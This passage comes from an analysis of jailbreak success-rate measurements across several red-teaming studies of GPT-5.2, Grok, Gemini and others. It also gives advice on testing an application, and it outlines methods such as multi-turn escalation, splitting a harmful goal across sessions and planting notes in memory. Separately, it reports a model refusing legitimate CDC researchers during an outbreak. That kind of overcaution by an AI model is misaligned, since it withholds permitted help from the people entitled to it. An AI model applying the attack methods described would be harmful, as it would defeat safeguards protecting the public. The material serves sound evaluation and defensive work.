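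Crescendo's poor result may be partly due to how attacks were counted. If each turn counts as an attack, Crescendo's opening questions count as failures, even though they aren't meant to elicit anything forbidden. Role-play can ask for the forbidden content in the first turn, so it needn't accumulate these early failures.

The target model mattered much more than the attack strategy. The five strategies' averages were within 10 points of each other, but for any one strategy, the weakest and strongest models were 80 to 89 points apart. Conley and Chang want developers to publish a rate for each strategy with every release. That would be useful, as long as readers don't assume the strategies' average ranking holds generally.

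### Cisco's interest in the result

Chang and colleagues used AI Validation, part of Cisco's AI Defense product, and state in a disclaimer that their findings are meant to show "the value of professional AI security solutions". Chang also co-wrote a product announcement, *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* (Chang and Varakantam, 2026). Cisco sells protection for models, so it benefits when customers believe that the models' own safeguards fail in conversation. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it is a reason to want them checked by someone without a product to sell.

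*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, an academic evaluation from January 2026, used established jailbreaks against several of the same models. According to its project page, GPT-5.2 was the most robust, with a "worst-case safety" of 82%, while Grok 4.1 Fast scored 4%. The models often blocked static templates but were very vulnerable to multi-turn attacks such as X-Teaming. These results match Cisco's on which of the two models is weaker and on multi-turn attacks being generally more effective. They don't show how much of the difference comes from conversation, because X-Teaming also plans, adapts and retries far more than a template does.

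### Promptfoo's test of GPT-5.2

Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* (2025) is better matched in one important respect. Promptfoo generated requests in 43 risk categories, sent them unchanged as a baseline, and then used the same underlying requests in a single-turn strategy, Meta-Agent, and a multi-turn strategy, Hydra. Both strategies adapt, so the comparison confuses the effect of conversation with that of adaptation less than most comparisons do.

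| Delivery | Successful attacks, reasoning off | ASR, reasoning off | ASR, low reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 9 of 210 | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Meta-Agent (single-turn) | 122 of 200 | 61.0% | 55.1% |
| Hydra (multi-turn) | 161 of 205 | 78.5% | 61.8% |

The headline figures come from the version with reasoning switched off. When Promptfoo repeated the test later that day with a low level of reasoning, Hydra's lead over Meta-Agent shrank from 17.5 points to 6.7. With about 200 attacks on each side, chance could produce a gap of nearly 10 points, so the second run doesn't clearly show which strategy is stronger. As with Grok, reasoning protected the model more against multi-turn attacks than single-turn ones. It had no visible benefit for plain requests, which the model nearly always refused anyway.

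An attack in this test is a group of related tries, called probes, and it counts as a success if any of them works. Promptfoo sent 4,229 probes in the first run. If each baseline attack used one, the other two strategies averaged about ten per attack. Ten independent plain requests, each with a 4.3% chance of success, would produce at least one success no more than 36% of the time, so extra tries don't explain the whole rise to 61% or 78.5%. They could still explain much of it, and each extra reply is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. The second run used 5,615 probes because the adaptive strategies ran longer when the target resisted. The stronger version therefore faced more probes, so the benefit of reasoning may be somewhat larger than it looks.

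Minor and serious harms also count equally in an average over all 43 categories. With low reasoning, every attempt to get the model to impersonate an organisation or person succeeded, as did 87% of those aimed at profanity. One example Promptfoo published is a twelve-line poem insulting Elon Musk. Others were much more serious, including drug synthesis instructions. People reviewed the results for the most dangerous categories.

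The test meets Promptfoo's own standard for reporting an ASR fairly well. The company publishes the configuration and the raw counts, so anyone can repeat the test, but it doesn't publish the number of tries per attack or the judge's error rate.

Three groups have tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. Promptfoo's multi-turn attacks succeeded 78.5% of the time with the model's reasoning off and 61.8% with a little reasoning, while Cisco's succeeded 23.5% of the time. The academic evaluation reported 82% worst-case safety, which implies an 18% failure rate. The groups used different goals, settings, attackers and units, and together these differences changed the result by far more than switching from single-turn to multi-turn attacks did in Promptfoo's own test.

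### Results from late 2026

GPT-5.2 and the other models above are no longer the newest. Gray Swan maintains two benchmarks that measure how well safeguards resist requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and has run them on 54 models. Each rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
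| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Each headline rate on the tracker's front page combines single-message and multi-turn attacks, so the page is useful for comparing models but not for comparing ways of attacking them.

Gray Swan relaunched its contests in October with $300,000 in prizes, as Kahn reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). The 2.8% success rate from its November contest looks very low next to Cisco's figures, but it counts each message as an attempt. A conversation that succeeds with its tenth message therefore adds one success and nine failures. If every conversation had run to ten messages and produced at most one success, the same totals (157,308 successes in 5.7 million messages) would give a success rate of about 28% per conversation. The actual rate would depend on how long the conversations were,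 but a determined person's chance of getting through is clearly higher than 2.8%.

Skill also varied widely among participants. About a quarter of them had any success, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. Presumably many of them found a working method and reused it across models and goals. For an application's owner, the best attacker therefore matters more than the average one, particularly if the best attacker shares the method.

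Cisco followed up in July 2026 with a test on biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The article gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, but these are probably the results of Cisco's May study, which covered all kinds of content, not just biology, and reported the same range for the same number of models. The article also reports that Claude had refused to help researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Safeguards that lower the attack success rate can also block people with good reasons to ask.

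### Cost and severity

All these rates depend on a number of tries fixed in advance. FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to break a model's safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares four models under identical conditions, with the attacker seeking help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the only two whose safeguards broke, each for under $300.

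Cost puts single messages and conversations on the same scale. If each independent try costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

c / p.

A single message that costs one cent and works once in 200 tries costs the attacker $2 per success. A conversation that costs 20 cents and works one time in five costs $1 per success, so an ASR forty times as high only halves the attacker's cost. A conversation also costs more than the same number of separate messages, because the model processes the earlier turns again with each new one.

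The cost estimate depends on the testers' skill and how much they value their time. A more skilled team might spend less and still break a model that these testers could not break within their budget. The cost can also suddenly fall to almost nothing once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, as happened with DeepSeek.

Neither an ASR nor a price measures how much harm a jailbreak can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The proposal resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security specialists use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

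The poem about Elon Musk would presumably score very low on capability, no matter how reliably the attack works. A template that works on every dangerous subject and takes a few minutes to copy would score high on all three. Such a scale might have helped in the dispute over Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic's account is right, the reported jailbreak gave attackers little beyond what defenders get from the model every day. The grades will still involve judgment, and the companies in the Forum have an interest in how severe their own models' failures appear.

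### Choosing tests for an application

Most testers want to know whether their own application is safe enough, rather than how models rank against each other. Which attacks to run depends mainly on what the application retains from earlier messages.

| Test | Stateless application | Stateful application |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | Yes | Yes, each time in a new conversation |
| Fixed templates and encodings | Yes | Yes |
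| Refinement by an attacker model | Yes | Yes, each time in a new conversation |
| Goal split into harmless parts | Yes, judging all the replies together | Yes, in one conversation and across several |
| Scripted conversation | No | Yes |
| Adaptive conversation, such as Crescendo | Only if the attacker can paste in a transcript | Yes, deleting refusals only if users can |
| Harmful note planted in memory | No | Yes, if the application stores notes |

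A stateful application also needs single-turn tests, because an attacker can always start a new conversation. The Nova models show that a model can have a low attack success rate over multiple turns and still have a very high one in a single turn.

A stateless application isn't safe from every attack that Cisco calls multi-turn. Splitting a request into parts works even if the target forgets each one, since the attacker can put the answers together. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, read criminals' prompt logs and found them dividing tasks among several sessions. A judge that reads one reply at a time will miss this. At the online shop, one customer could ask how many letters the staff discount code has, then come back for the first letter, then the second, and no single reply would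 reveal the code.

Every strategy should get the same number of messages. Suppose the shop's tester has 20 goals, such as obtaining the staff code, an unauthorised refund or another customer's address. With ten runs per goal and ten messages per run, each strategy gets 2,000 messages. Testing a stateless assistant with plain requests, templates and refinement would take 6,000 messages. Testing a stateful assistant would take another 4,000, for a scripted and an adaptive conversation. For each strategy, the tester can report the share of goals achieved in an average run and the share achieved at least once in ten runs, alongside the judge's error rates.

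The report should also name the exact configuration. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compared versions of OpenAI's model. An early version without the separate biological filters rarely refused requests about evading screening, while an updated version and every version with the full production safeguards refused all of them. Calling them all "GPT-6.2 Astra" would hide these differences. The shop should test the version its customers use, with the same system prompt, filters and reasoning setting. A second run without the filters would show how much the results depend on them.

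The same test should include harmless requests, because an assistant that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. The results also need a date, because a model's answers can change from day to day. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (SecureBio, 2026) reports such changes on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign, that SecureBio regularly sends to models. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

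Conley and Chang suggest holding back a release if the success rate of any of the three most effective kinds of prompt rises by more than 3 points. They chose 3 because the margin of error for a model's overall single-turn rate was at most 2.1 points. But the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 3 points, and the margin is larger for a single kind of prompt, which makes up only part of the 2,006 prompts. With 100 prompts of one kind and a success rate near 37%, the margin is more than 9 points for one release and about 13 for the difference between two. With a 3-point threshold, the shop's tester would often hold back harmless updates, and would do better to rerun the prompts behind the increase before deciding.
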